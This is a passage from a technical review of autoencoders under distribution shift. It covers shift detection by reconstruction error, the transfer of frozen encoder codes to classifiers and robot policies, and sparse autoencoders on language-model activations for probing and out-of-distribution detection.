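Feng and colleagues use reconstruction error to detect fog and darkness, because motion is hard to measure when almost nothing is visible. They increase the error for images that are simpler than the training images, as measured by entropy. (Their printed formula takes a minimum where this description requires a maximum.) With a VAE trained on Japanese characters, the same correction raised the AUROC for detecting MNIST digits from 0.504 to 0.939. The correction works in this case because the digits are simpler than the characters. It would not help with a shift that leaves complexity unchanged.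 Rain, for example, hardly altered the entropy of the driving images.

### Why small shifts are harder to detect

Most of these tests, like the earlier test of latent paths, involve deciding whether an image comes from the training dataset or a different one. They are easy to set up because the source of each image is already known. They are also easy to pass, because two datasets usually differ in texture, contrast, sharpness and content at once, and a score needs to respond to only one of these differences.

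When a shift is small, many test images may be no different from training images, which limits how well any detector can do by scoring one image at a time. In the earlier example, eights rise from 10% to 50% of all digits, while each kind of digit looks the same as before. The best score for a single image is therefore whether it shows an eight. If we draw one image from each distribution, the probability that the shifted one is an eight and the ordinary one is not is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. In half of all pairs, both images get the same score. Counting these ties as half a success gives an AUROC of 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70, and no autoencoder can do better. A batch of 100 images would still make the change obvious, because it would contain about 50 eights instead of 10.

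When images change gradually, there is also no natural boundary between familiar and unfamiliar. Digits can be rotated one degree at a time, for example, and some people already write at a slant. The tester has to decide how much rotation should trigger the alarm, based on what the system will do with the image.

### Detected shifts and harmful shifts

When the reconstruction is the product, as in image compression, its error directly measures the harm a shift causes, apart from the faults of pixel error discussed earlier. The operator needs to know only whether the copy is good enough, not whether the image is unfamiliar. The error is harder to rely on when it is used as a warning about something else, such as a classifier's mistakes or a fault in a machine.

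Good generalisation can make reconstruction error worse at detecting a shift. An autoencoder that has learned to combine animals and textures will reproduce a striped elephant with little error, so the error won't flag the image as unusual. This is useful if the downstream classifier can also handle striped elphants, but dangerous if it can't. Compositional consistency, the training method that makes the encoder recover recombined codes, has the same effect on impossible scenes. If E(D(z′)) = z′, the autoencoder reconstructs the image D(z′) exactly, whether or not the scene makes sense.

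Normalised autoencoders, which *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* builds on, use the reconstruction error to define a probability distribution in which lower error means higher probability. Since probabilities must add up to 1, training has to raise the error outside the data as well as lower it inside. This makes the error a more reliable sign of an anomaly, but by design it also discourages the network from reconstructing unfamiliar images, including valid ones.

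Finding out whether a detected shift matters requires measuring the downstream system's accuracy on labelled examples of both the inputs the alarm flags and those it passes. If accuracy is equally high in both groups, the alarm is reacting to harmless variation. If accuracy is low among the inputs that pass, the score does not detect the harmful shift, and moving the threshold will help little.

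## Using the latent code in another task after a shift

Many systems discard the decoder after training, freeze the encoder's weights and give the code to a downstream head h, so the output for an input x is h(E(x)). The head may be a classifier, a robot's controller or a probe that predicts a property from a language model's activations. Without a decoder, two of the failures described in the first section can still occur after a shift. The encoder can produce a wrong code, or the head can produce a wrong output from a good code.

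The classifier that mistook the striped elephant for a zebra made poor use of a good code. Training can lead to this. Suppose one coordinate is 3 for red objects and −3 for blue ones, and another is 1 for balls and −1 for cubes. In the training data, every ball is red and every cube is blue. If a linear classifier that separates balls from cubes starts with weights of zero, every training image pushes the weights in the same direction, (3, 1). Colour then contributes nine times as much to the score as shape does (3 × 3 compared with 1 × 1). The classifier gets every training image right but labels every red cube a ball.

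### What retraining the head can show

Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022), in *How Robust Is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, use retraining to divide the loss of accuracy into two parts. Let a be the head's accuracy on ordinary test data, a′ the same head's accuracy on shifted data, and a″ the accuracy on shifted data of a new head trained on shifted examples. The encoder stays frozen throughout. Then

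a − a′ = (a − a″) + (a″ − a′)

They call the first bracket "shift sensitivity" and the second "linear head bias". A large head bias means that the shifted codes still contain the information needed to predict the answer, but the original head cannot extract it.

A loss classed as head bias can still come from the encoder. Suppose healthy tissue has a code of −1 and a tumour has a code of 1, and the head puts its threshold at 0. A new scanner adds 3 to every code. The original head now labels everything a tumour, while a retrained head moves its threshold to 3 and makes no mistakes. The formula counts the whole loss as head bias, even though the codes moved and the original head did not change. Retraining therefore shows whether the codes still contain the information in a form the head can use, but not why the original head failed.

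### Supervised, self-supervised and autoencoder codes

Shi and colleagues compared three ways to train an encoder. A supervised encoder learns to predict labels. A self-supervised encoder learns, without labels, to give similar codes to two altered versions of the same image, such as two crops. The third way was to train the encoder as part of an autoencoder, either a plain one or one of three kinds of VAE. They expected supervised encoders to do worst, because a network that can predict the label from one feature doesn't need to learn a second. An autoencoder needs both features to rebuild the image.

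Two of the datasets were synthetic. In one, each image joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or a plane. During training, a 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a plane, while the shifted data paired them at random. The other was a coloured version of dSprites in which colour indicated the shape in the training data but not in the shifted data.

The two realistic datasets were Camelyon17, which has tissue scans from different hospitals, and FMoW, which has satellite images from five continents. Shi and colleagues also made versions with an adjustable shift by selecting training images so that an image's source predicted its label. With two hospitals, for example, the strongest version would take all the healthy tissue from one and all the tumours from the other.

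The table shows percentage accuracy on shifted data, first with the original head and then with a retrained one. The original-head figures come from subtracting the reported head bias. For satellite images, the figures are for the group of images with the lowest accuracy.

| Task after the shift | Autoencoders | Self-supervised | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car or plane, next to a random digit | 50.6 → 79.9 | 51.3 → 86.1 | 50.7 → 51.5 |
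| Shape, with random colour | 33.4 → 52.5 | 33.4 → 82.7 | 33.3 → 44.0 |
| Tumours, original dataset | 55.2 → 86.9 | 81.0 → 89.8 | 79.4 → 86.8 |
| Tumours, strongest adjustable shift | 65.1 → 83.1 | 76.8 → 80.9 | 67.5 → 73.4 |
| Satellite images, original dataset | 15.5 → 22.8 | 22.3 → 29.6 | 28.7 → 35.6 |
| Satellite images, strongest adjustable shift | 14.9 → 18.3 | 19.7 → 26.9 | 20.4 → 25.7 |

On the synthetic data, the original heads did no better than guessing with any kind of encoder. With retrained heads, results differed widely: self-supervised codes performed best, followed by autoencoder codes and then supervised codes. The supervised encoder was still close to chance at telling cars from planes.

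This ranking depends on a perfect correlation in the training data. When colour predicted shape only imperfectly, retrained heads recovered the shape perfectly from both supervised and self-supervised codes. With autoencoder codes, accuracy stayed at about 50% however strong the correlation was. The autoencoders may well have encoded the shape in a form that a linear head cannot decode. In the tests by Mahon and colleagues described earlier, a small nonlinear network extracted far more information from dSprites codes than a linear classifier did.

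On the original tissue scans, the three kinds of encoder finished within 3 points of each other after retraining. On satellite images, the supervised encoder beat the autoencoders by 12.8 points. Shi and colleagues suggest that autoencoders waste capacity on fine pixel detail in complex images. Under the strongest adjustable shift, the autoencoders led the supervised encoder by 9.7 points on tissue, though the supervised result varied by about 6 points between runs. On satellite images, the self-supervised encoders led the supervised one by only 1.2 points. (The paper's text puts the self-supervised lead over supervised training at 10 points on tissue and 2 on satellite images, but its tables give 7.5 and 1.2.)

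Shi and colleagues also stress that autoencoders lose the least accuracy on realistic data, but their low starting accuracy limits how much they can lose. Shift sensitivity on the original satellite dataset was 5.0 points for autoencoders, 9.1 for self-supervised encoders and 37.7 for the supervised one. The autoencoders fell from 27.8% to 22.8%, while the supervised encoder fell from 73.3% to 35.6% and was still well ahead.

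Shift sensitivity also relies on someone retraining the head. With the original heads, autoencoders came last in all four tests on real images. On the original tissue scans, the three kinds of VAE scored 49% to 51% with those heads, and the plain autoencoder scored 72%. Under the strongest adjustable shift, however, the plain autoencoder scored 41% and the VAEs scored 69% to 77%. The codes were evidently useful for detecting tumours, but nobody could rely on them without labelled scans from the new hospital.

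### New to the head or new to the encoder

One can tell the two failures apart by controlling what the encoder trains on. *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings* (Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues, 2020) did this with a million simulated images of a robot finger beside a coloured cube. Seven factors varied: the angles of the finger's three joints, the cube's position along two axes, its rotation and its colour. The dataset also includes 1,809 labelled photographs of the real robot.

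They trained 1,080 VAEs on cubes in eight of twelve possible colours, froze the encoders and trained heads to predict every factor except colour. The tests fell into two groups:

- **A shift new only to the head.** The head trained on one or four of the eight colours, and the test images showed the others. The encoder had trained on all of them, so its codes should have been reliable.
- **A shift new to the encoder.** The head trained on all eight colours, and the test images showed the four remaining colours or the real robot.

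Half the VAEs were trained on pairs of images that differed in only one factor, a form of weak supervision that encourages disentanglement. Of these VAEs, 29% scored above 99% on a standard disentanglement metric. The VAEs trained without such pairs learned entangled codes.

| Test images | Effect of a more disentangled code | Effect of noise in the encoder's training images |
|---|---|---|
| Colours new only to the head | Lower error, especially with decision trees | None |
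| Colours new to the encoder | Slightly lower error with decision trees | Clearly lower error |
| Photographs of the real robot | Minor at best | Clearly lower error |

Disentanglement can help the head, as a small example shows. Suppose the head learns to predict a cube's position p, and trains only on red cubes, whose colour c is 1. If the code is (p + c, p − c), the head can learn to subtract 1 from the first coordinate, which is right for every red cube but wrong by 2 for a cube with c = 3. If the code is (p, c), the second coordinate is always 1 during training. A decision tree tests one coordinate at a time, so it cannot use the second to tell training images apart, and it ignores colour even after the shift.

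Neural-network heads can combine coordinates more easily, and for them the benefit was mild. It appeared mainly when disentanglement was almost perfect.

When the colour was new to the encoder, even a perfectly disentangled model could get the other factors wrong. In the reconstructions shown in *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (Dittadi, 2023), the cube always had one of the familiar colours, as expected, but its rotation was often wrong too. A head that needed only the rotation would therefore have failed because of a change in colour.

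Adding noise to the training images made the encoder more reliable. Dittadi and colleagues combined fine noise in every colour value with smooth patches of lighter and darker grey. With encoders trained this way, the heads located the cube in real photographs with an average error below 5% of its range on each axis, even though both encoders and heads had trained only on simulated images. Other kinds of noise might not work as well, because the smooth patches imitated the uneven lighting in those photographs.

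### Controlling a robot with the code

Predicting a cube's position is much easier than using it to control a robot. In *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2021) therefore replaced the head with a policy, a network that learns by trial and error to choose the robot's movements. The policy received the joint angles and speeds directly, so it needed the code mainly to find the cube. They trained 11,520 policies in simulation, using codes from 240 frozen encoders. Each policy learned either to reach the cube or to push it to a target, and trained with four cube colours.

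Disentanglement itself did not improve reaching. When the colour was new only to the policy, policies using more disentangled codes reached slightly better, but those codes also tended to contain more information about the factors. The relationship disappeared when Träuble and colleagues compared each encoder with others from which a small network could read the factors about equally well. Dittadi's thesis suggests how such a link could arise. The weakly supervised models that failed to disentangle every factor had typically not encoded the cube's rotation, which changes few pixels, so a low disentanglement score partly reflected missing information.

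Some policies still worked after large changes to the object. When a sphere in a colour from the policy's training replaced the cube, every policy brought the finger within 5 cm of it on average. When the sphere's colour was also new to the encoder, almost 70% of policies still did so. Reaching depends on an object's position, which the codes evidently still captured well even though no encoder had trained on a sphere. The policies would probably have failed at a task that depended on the object's shape.

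The policies also worked on the real robot without further training. Träuble and colleagues first tested 960 reaching policies with a red cube, and many brought the finger close to it. Policies whose encoders had trained with noise did better. The researchers then chose 50 policies whose encoders had done well on real photographs and tested them with green and blue cubes. About 80% of these policies placed the finger less than 5 cm from the cube. A policy chosen at random would probably do worse, because these 50 were selected for their encoders' performance. For pushing, the paper shows successful examples on the real robot but gives no success rate.

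The most useful result may be a way to choose encoders before training policies on them. A designer can train a small factor predictor on each encoder's codes, test it on labelled images with the expected kind of shift, and train policies only for the best encoders. This saves computation, because reaching took about 1,000 times as much to learn as factor prediction, and pushing took about ten times as much as reaching. For reaching in simulation with colours new to the encoder, the rank correlation between the predictor's test score and the policies' reward was at least 0.8 (1 would mean an identical ranking). The encoder's ELBO on familiar images had a rank correlation with reward of about 0.4 when the colours were new only to the policy, and about zero when they were new to the encoder.

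### Why disentanglement does not rescue withheld combinations

Disentanglement predicted the error of the factor-prediction heads, yet in earlier sections disentangled models failed on many withheld combinations. These results are compatible because disentanglement describes how the encoder arranges the codes of familiar images. For example, a head may be trained on codes of red cubes and then tested on codes of blue ones. If the encoder was trained on both, it can supply correct codes, and their arrangement determines how easily the head can use them. But if the encoder was never trained on squares in the right half of the image, it may encode them as ellipses, and then no arrangement of the coordinates can help the head find the right shape.

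The robot encoders were trained on a random sample of a million images, about 0.065% of the 1.52 billion feasible ones. The cube's position has 30 possible values on each axis, or 900 pairs, so the average pair appeared in about 1,100 training images. A new image therefore differed from the training images only in its exact combination of many factors, and unlike the withheld squares, it had similar training images on all sides.

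### Masked autoencoders under corruption and changes of style

The autoencoders in these experiments were small by current standards. Masked autoencoders are more commonly used to encode large photograph collections, and recent studies have tested them on corrupted images. Most of these studies use ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage to ImageNet at five strengths.

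*Joint Embedding vs Reconstruction* (2025) compares a masked autoencoder with two self-supervised encoders, DINO and BYOL, by training linear heads on their codes. From the weakest to the strongest corruption, accuracy fell by an average of 25.1% for the masked autoencoder, 10.5% for DINO and 12.4% for BYOL. The paper attributes the difference to the training objective, since an autoencoder has to reproduce detail irrelevant to the object's class. Shi and colleagues gave a similar explanation for their satellite images. However, the experiment used corruption to control the amount of irrelevant detail, so the drop may not reflect what happens when training images are clean and test images are corrupted.

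*Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a masked autoencoder fine-tuned with labels was strongly robust to the corruptions in ImageNet-C. It still classified 60.8% of images correctly after the 90% of patches it attended to most were hidden. This result does not show how a frozen code would perform, because fine-tuning changed the encoder as well as the head. Hidden patches are also a familiar kind of damage for a network that learned by filling them in. The same model struggled with ImageNet-R, which contains paintings and other artistic versions of familiar objects, and with ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because they mislead classifiers.

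Changing the training loss can make masked autoencoders' codes easier for a linear head to use. *A Theoretical Framework for Masked Pretraining (MPT)* (2026) adds a term that spreads the codes of different images more evenly through the code space. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, this raised a linear head's accuracy from 61.2% to 67.5% for one masked autoencoder and from 54.3% to 61.1% for another. Making the term's weight ten times larger lowered the first model's accuracy to 45.1%. The paper also reports better results on ImageNet-C and suggests that corruption is less likely to push a code into another class's region when the classes are further apart.

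These studies extend the earlier findings to larger models. Autoencoder codes can contain useful information that a linear head extracts poorly, and a model that tolerates one kind of shift may not tolerate another. None of the three results compares an original head with one retrained on shifted images while the encoder stays frozen, so we cannot tell from them how much of the lost accuracy a new head would recover.

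## Sparse autoencoders on language model activations

An autoencoder can also take its input from inside another neural network. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each layer represents every token as an activation, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The individual numbers are hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites the list as a combination of a few entries from a much larger dictionary. Researchers hope these entries correspond to ideas a person can name, such as "mentions of living rooms".

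For an activation y, a typical SAE computes

h = ReLU(Wy + b) and ŷ = Dh

The encoder's output h is the latent code, and its coordinates are known as features. Each feature has its own column in the decoder matrix D, which is a fixed direction in activation space. The reconstruction ŷ adds up these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. Training minimises

‖y − Dh‖² + λ Σᵢ hᵢ

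where the second term pushes most features to zero. A top-k SAE drops this term and keeps only the k strongest features, while a JumpReLU SAE zeroes every feature below a learned threshold. One SAE for the language model Llama 3.1 8B has 65,536 features for activations of 4,096 numbers.

Researchers often name a feature after what the texts that activate it most strongly have in common. They can then use the feature to see which ideas are active when the model processes other texts, or as an input to a classifier. Both uses depend on the feature keeping its meaning on new text. If the living-room feature also responded to kitchens in French sentences, its name would be misleading.

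### Why a new combination is hard to encode

When the dictionary has more entries than the activation has dimensions, infinitely many codes produce the same activation, but requiring the code to be sparse narrows the choice. According to compressed sensing theory, if only k of n features are active and the feature directions are sufficiently random, roughly k·ln(n/k) dimensions are enough to recover the active features. For a million features with 100 active at once, *Stop Probing, Start Coding* estimates that recovery takes about 920 dimensions, or about 20,000 if the method has to be linear. Both figures leave out constant factors. A typical activation has 4,096 dimensions, which is between the two figures, so it may determine its features completely even though no linear readout can extract them.

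An SAE's encoder is only slightly more flexible than a linear readout, because it consists of a linear map and a cut-off. Suppose activations are two-dimensional and three features point in directions 120° apart. In training, features 1 and 2 occur together, and so do features 2 and 3, but features 1 and 3 never do. Before the cut-off, the encoder's unit for feature 1 responds to the three directions with 1, 0 and −1. This unit gives the right strength for feature 1 on every training activation. But when features 1 and 3 occur together with strengths a and c, it outputs max(0, a − c). If both strengths are 1, the code wrongly shows feature 1 as absent. The error comes from the encoder, since the linear decoder is additive and would produce the right activation from the right code.

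A linear probe on the raw activations has the same weakness. Suppose the probe is trained to detect whether feature 1 is stronger than 0.5. The rule that works perfectly in training becomes a − c > 0.5 on the new pair. If a and c are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probe is right only 62.5% of the time.

Per-sample sparse coding avoids a trained encoder by searching for the code of each activation separately. It minimises

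½‖y − Dh‖² + λ Σᵢ |hᵢ|

FISTA, a standard algorithm, starts from a code of zeros. In each round it adjusts the code to reduce the reconstruction error, then shrinks every entry towards zero and sets the smallest ones to exactly zero. It typically runs for 100 to 300 rounds. In the example, if strengths cannot be negative, the correct code is the only one with at most two active features that reproduces the activation. The search therefore does not depend on whether features 1 and 3 occurred together in training.

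### Tests with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so *Stop Probing, Start Coding* tests feature recovery on synthetic data, where the true features are known. Each data point has n latent variables, of which k are active, with random strengths between 0 and 1. A random matrix, the true dictionary, maps them to an activation vector with fewer than n dimensions. Whenever the first variable is active, the other active variables all come from the first half of the n variables in the training data, and from the second half in the test data. Every variable in the test data also appears in the training data, but the first one appears in new combinations.

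A code's score is the average correlation between each variable and the one coordinate matched to it. A score of 1 means the code recovers the variables perfectly, apart from their order and scale.

With the true dictionary, per-sample coding recovered the variables almost perfectly once activations had more than about 2k·ln(n/k) numbers, where n is the number of variables and k is how many are active. For 100 variables with ten active, this threshold is 46 numbers. SAEs also improved with longer activations, but their scores levelled off between 0.2 and 0.5, even well above the threshold. The researchers also trained a classifier to tell from the code whether the first variable exceeded 0.5. With per-sample codes from the true dictionary, it classified about 97% of the new combinations correctly, whether there were 50 variables or 10,000.

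A larger encoder did not help with the missing combination in the small synthetic test described earlier, and more training data did not solve the problem either. With 100 variables and up to 100,000 examples, ReLU and top-k SAEs levelled off at scores of about 0.35 to 0.45, while JumpReLU SAEs fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1. These scores are for familiar combinations, so the SAEs recovered the variables poorly even before the shift.

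No one knows the true dictionary for a real language model, so the researchers also learned a dictionary from the data by alternating between finding codes with FISTA and adjusting the dictionary to fit them. With 100 variables, this method's score rose from about 0.5 with 100 training examples to 0.98 with 1,000. A classifier using its codes correctly classified 88% of the new combinations, compared with 68% for a linear probe on the raw activations. Classifiers using SAE codes did worse than the probe. But with 10,000 variables, the learned dictionary's score fell to about 0.3.

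### A poor encoder or a poor dictionary

An SAE can give a wrong code because its encoder picks the wrong features or because the directions in its dictionary are wrong. Per-sample coding replaces only the encoder, so it helps little if the dictionary is wrong. To find out which part caused the errors, the researchers froze each trained SAE's dictionary and used FISTA to find the codes.

For most SAEs, these codes scored between about 0.15 and 0.4, compared with 0.75 to 0.95 for codes from the separately learned dictionary. Varying λ over three orders of magnitude brought modest gains at best. If only the encoder had been at fault, the two sets of codes should have scored about the same. The paper concludes that the dictionary is the limiting factor, although the encoder fails too.

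The conclusion understates one exception, top-k SAEs, for which the encoder was a larger problem than the dictionary. With 100 variables, their dictionary directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones. FISTA with this dictionary scored about 0.87 on new combinations, but only about half of the features that the SAE's own encoder activated were correct.

With 5,000 variables, the learned directions mostly had little in common with the true ones. When ten variables were active, a ReLU encoder activated about 120 features, of which only about one was correct. Learning the dictionary separately did not help at this size, so per-sample coding can handle new combinations only if it starts with a good dictionary. SAEs for language models often have more features than the largest of these synthetic dictionaries.

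### Probes on shifted text

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAE features help with a practical task, training classifiers on a language model's activations. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline appeared on a front page. For most experiments they used Gemma 2 9B and ready-made SAEs. Each SAE probe was a logistic regression on the features whose average strength differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes mainly with an ordinary logistic regression on the raw activations.

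For eight of the tasks, they compared the two methods on 300 shifted examples each:

| Number of tasks | Shift |
|---|---|
| 2 | Harder versions of tests of grammar and logical entailment |
| 3 | Text in a different language |
| 3 | Altered spellings or forms of names, or cartoon characters in place of historical figures |

Logistic regression on the raw activations generally outperformed the SAE probe on the shifted examples, which is evidence against the hope that features with a clear meaning would make a classifier more robust. Logistic regression also did better on average without a shift, so this does not show that the shift damaged the SAE features more than the raw activations.

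Kantamneni and colleagues considered two explanations. The probe might rely on features that matched the answer only by coincidence in the training data, or it might rely on relevant features that stop working after the shift. To test the first, they took the eight strongest features for a task, then had one language model describe them and another rank them by relevance. When the task was to detect the phrase "living room", the feature for mentions of living rooms ranked first and one for materials in scientific experiments ranked last. Using only the top-ranked feature instead of all eight raised the AUROC on shifted text by 0.024 for this task and by 0.052 for a question-answering task. Irrelevant features therefore caused some of the errors, at least in these two tasks.

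*Stop Probing, Start Coding* argues that the poor results come from how SAEs compute their codes, and that activations may still be sparse combinations of meaningful directions. To support this, the researchers trained classifiers on two language models' activations for eight text datasets. The table shows the average accuracy.

| Input to the classifier | Pythia-70M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 92.21% | 95.62% |
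| SAE codes | 92.21% | 94.63% |
| Per-sample codes with a separately learned dictionary | 92.38% | 95.79% |

Per-sample coding did best on both models, but it beat the raw activations by less than 0.2 points. Its gain over the SAE on the larger model was clearer, at 1.2 points, and appeared on all eight datasets. However, the test texts came from the same distribution as the training texts, and according to the paper, no public benchmark withholds known combinations of ideas in natural language. The experiment therefore shows that per-sample coding is practical on real activations, but not that it still works when the distribution shifts.

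Evidence on transfer between kinds of text is mixed. The same paper summarises earlier work in which SAEs trained on general data often failed to find concepts that held up in other domains, while features transferred more reliably in specialised fields such as medical question answering and pathology. A specialised SAE may have an easier task because it covers a narrower range of data, but its features would not necessarily keep their meaning outside that field.

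### More features but fewer large coordinates

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how a language model's activations change when its input becomes unusual. One found that more SAE features become active, while the other found that the activations themselves become sparser.

In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) counted active features as they added typing errors to text. They trained a small language model on simple children's stories, which should contain almost no errors, and an SAE on the model's activations for the same stories. The model processed text one character at a time, and the errors never changed a word's length, so the number of tokens stayed the same. At the seventh of eight layers, text with an error in every word activated nearly 30% more distinct features than the clean version.

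They then repeated the test with Llama 3.1 8B and an SAE trained on its activations for chat conversations. On one set of multiple-choice exam questions, adding spelling errors to 75% of the words increased the number of active features by up to 10% and lowered the model's accuracy from 53.7% to 46.3%. The increase in active features is harder to interpret here because a misspelt word can split into more tokens, and each extra token can activate further features.

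Suresh and colleagues interpret the extra features as spurious concepts that the language model has inferred. But the SAE could be making mistakes on activations unlike those it was trained on. In the synthetic tests, a ReLU SAE activated about 120 features when only ten variables were active, so a feature count does not reliably measure how many concepts a model is using. The count also depends on how many features the tokens share. If two tokens both activate features 5 and 9, the count is two distinct features. If a typing error makes the second token activate features 12 and 30, the count rises to four, even though each token still activates only two.

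Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, did not use an SAE. They measured the activation of the last token at the last layer in its original coordinates. One of their measures is the share of the squared length that comes from the largest k% of the coordinates:

(sum of hᵢ² over the largest k%) / (sum of hᵢ² over all coordinates)

Here h is the activation itself. If ten coordinates all equal 1, the largest 10% account for a tenth of the sum of squares. If one of them rises to 3, it accounts for 9/18, or half.

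This share was higher for harder maths problems, for multiple-choice questions with more wrong answers, for prompts that contradicted what the model had learned, and for longer texts. Across the five difficulty levels of one maths benchmark, the absolute correlation between difficulty and sparsity was above 0.89 on every measure. The trend was weaker in the middle layers and too noisy to be reliable for single inputs.

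Most of these tests varied difficulty, which is not the same as distance from the training data. Adding wrong answers also lengthened the prompt, and length alone changed the sparsity. The most direct test of a shift used small models trained on artificial facts, with some combinations of logical rules withheld. In the largest of these models, after 2,500 training steps, the top 5% of coordinates held 29.6% of the squared length for memorised facts and 30.1% for withheld rule combinations. The smaller models showed no consistent difference.

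Jin and colleagues suggest that models first learn to rely on a few coordinates and later spread familiar inputs over more of them. Unfamiliar inputs would remain concentrated because the model had trained on them less. In the large model, the share held by the top 5% of coordinates rose from about 27.5% to nearly 32% early in training, then fell back to about 28% while accuracy stayed high. The explanation fits the results, but the differences between familiar and withheld facts were small.

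Both findings can be true at once, because a feature usually points in a direction that involves many coordinates. Suppose an activation has four numbers, and two features have these directions:

(½, ½, ½, ½) and (½, ½, −½, −½)

If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, all four coordinates are equally large. If both are active, their sum is (1, 1, 0, 0), so adding the second feature reduces the number of nonzero coordinates from four to two.

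The studies also used different layers, kinds of input and ways of counting, so they may not contradict each other. Measuring both quantities for the same tokens at the same layer would show whether they rise together.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs with sparse features

A simple count treats all features alike, although a rare feature is stronger evidence of an unusual input than a common one. Suresh and colleagues therefore combine feature strengths and reconstruction error in an energy score:

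F(y) = ‖y − Dh‖² / s + Σᵢ hᵢ log( (1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ )

Here s is the median reconstruction error on the SAE's training data, and pᵢ is the fraction of training examples on which feature i is active. At strength 1, a feature active on 1 in 1,000 examples adds 6.9 to the score, and a feature active on 1 in 10 adds 2.2.

The table shows the AUROC for separating clean stories from stories with typing errors, using the small language model.

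| Score | Errors in 20% of words | Errors in 80% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Distance from the training activations, scaled by their covariance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy of the model's predictions | 0.573 | 0.784 |

The energy score did best in both cases, though only modestly better than the distance measure. It also rose when the style changed without typing errors, averaging 528 for the training stories, 558 for modern poetry and 600 for Shakespeare. With Llama, the scores of clean and misspelt text overlapped more, probably because its training data included many typing errors. In the small model, SAEs trained from different starting weights gave nearly identical distributions of scores, even though such SAEs are known to learn different features. The energy score may therefore be more reliable than the name given to any single feature.

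Detecting a shift with these features is easier than correcting it. Suresh and colleagues fine-tuned Llama so that error-filled speech transcripts activated its SAE features more like clean text does. Its accuracy on questions about the transcripts rose from 49.5% to 58.3%, but its accuracy on clean text also rose, from 60.0% to 67.9%. Most of the improvement was therefore not specific to the shift, and the gap narrowed only from 10.5 points to 9.6.

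For images, there is evidence from a wider range of datasets. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained top-k SAEs on several layers of image classifiers that had learned from ImageNet. A top-k SAE always activates at most k features, so a feature count would be of little use. They instead compare the features with those of familiar images:

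1. Run the image through the classifier and record the predicted class.
2. Compute the SAE code at each chosen layer.
3. Measure the cosine similarity between each code and the average code of training images from the predicted class.
4. Average the similarities over the layers, and flag the image if the result is below a threshold.

The table compares this method's AUROC, in per cent, with that of the best of seven other methods on each dataset. The two classifiers are a transformer and ResNet-50, a convolutional network.

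| Foreign images | Transformer, SAE | Transformer, best other | ResNet-50, SAE | ResNet-50, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-Hard (objects similar to ImageNet's) | 72.6 | 72.6 | 64.3 | 72.5 |
| iNaturalist | 96.4 | 97.2 | 92.0 | 92.6 |
| Textures | 95.3 | 92.5 | 97.6 | 97.6 |
| MNIST | 98.6 | 94.7 | 99.8 | 99.9 |

The SAE method averaged 92.4 over all eight datasets with the transformer, against 89.4 for the best single competitor. With ResNet-50, it led by only 0.3 points. The smallest change of content was the hardest to detect, as with the image autoencoders described earlier, and the SAE method had no advantage there. Karmacharya and colleagues also report the best average results for shifts that leave an object's class unchanged, such as corruption.

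Some of the improvement came from the choice of layers. Adding middle layers to the final one raised the SAE method's AUROC on every dataset, and corrupted photographs were easier to distinguish in earlier layers than in the final one. But a nearest-neighbour method gained even more from the middle layers, and it did so with raw activations as well as with SAE codes.
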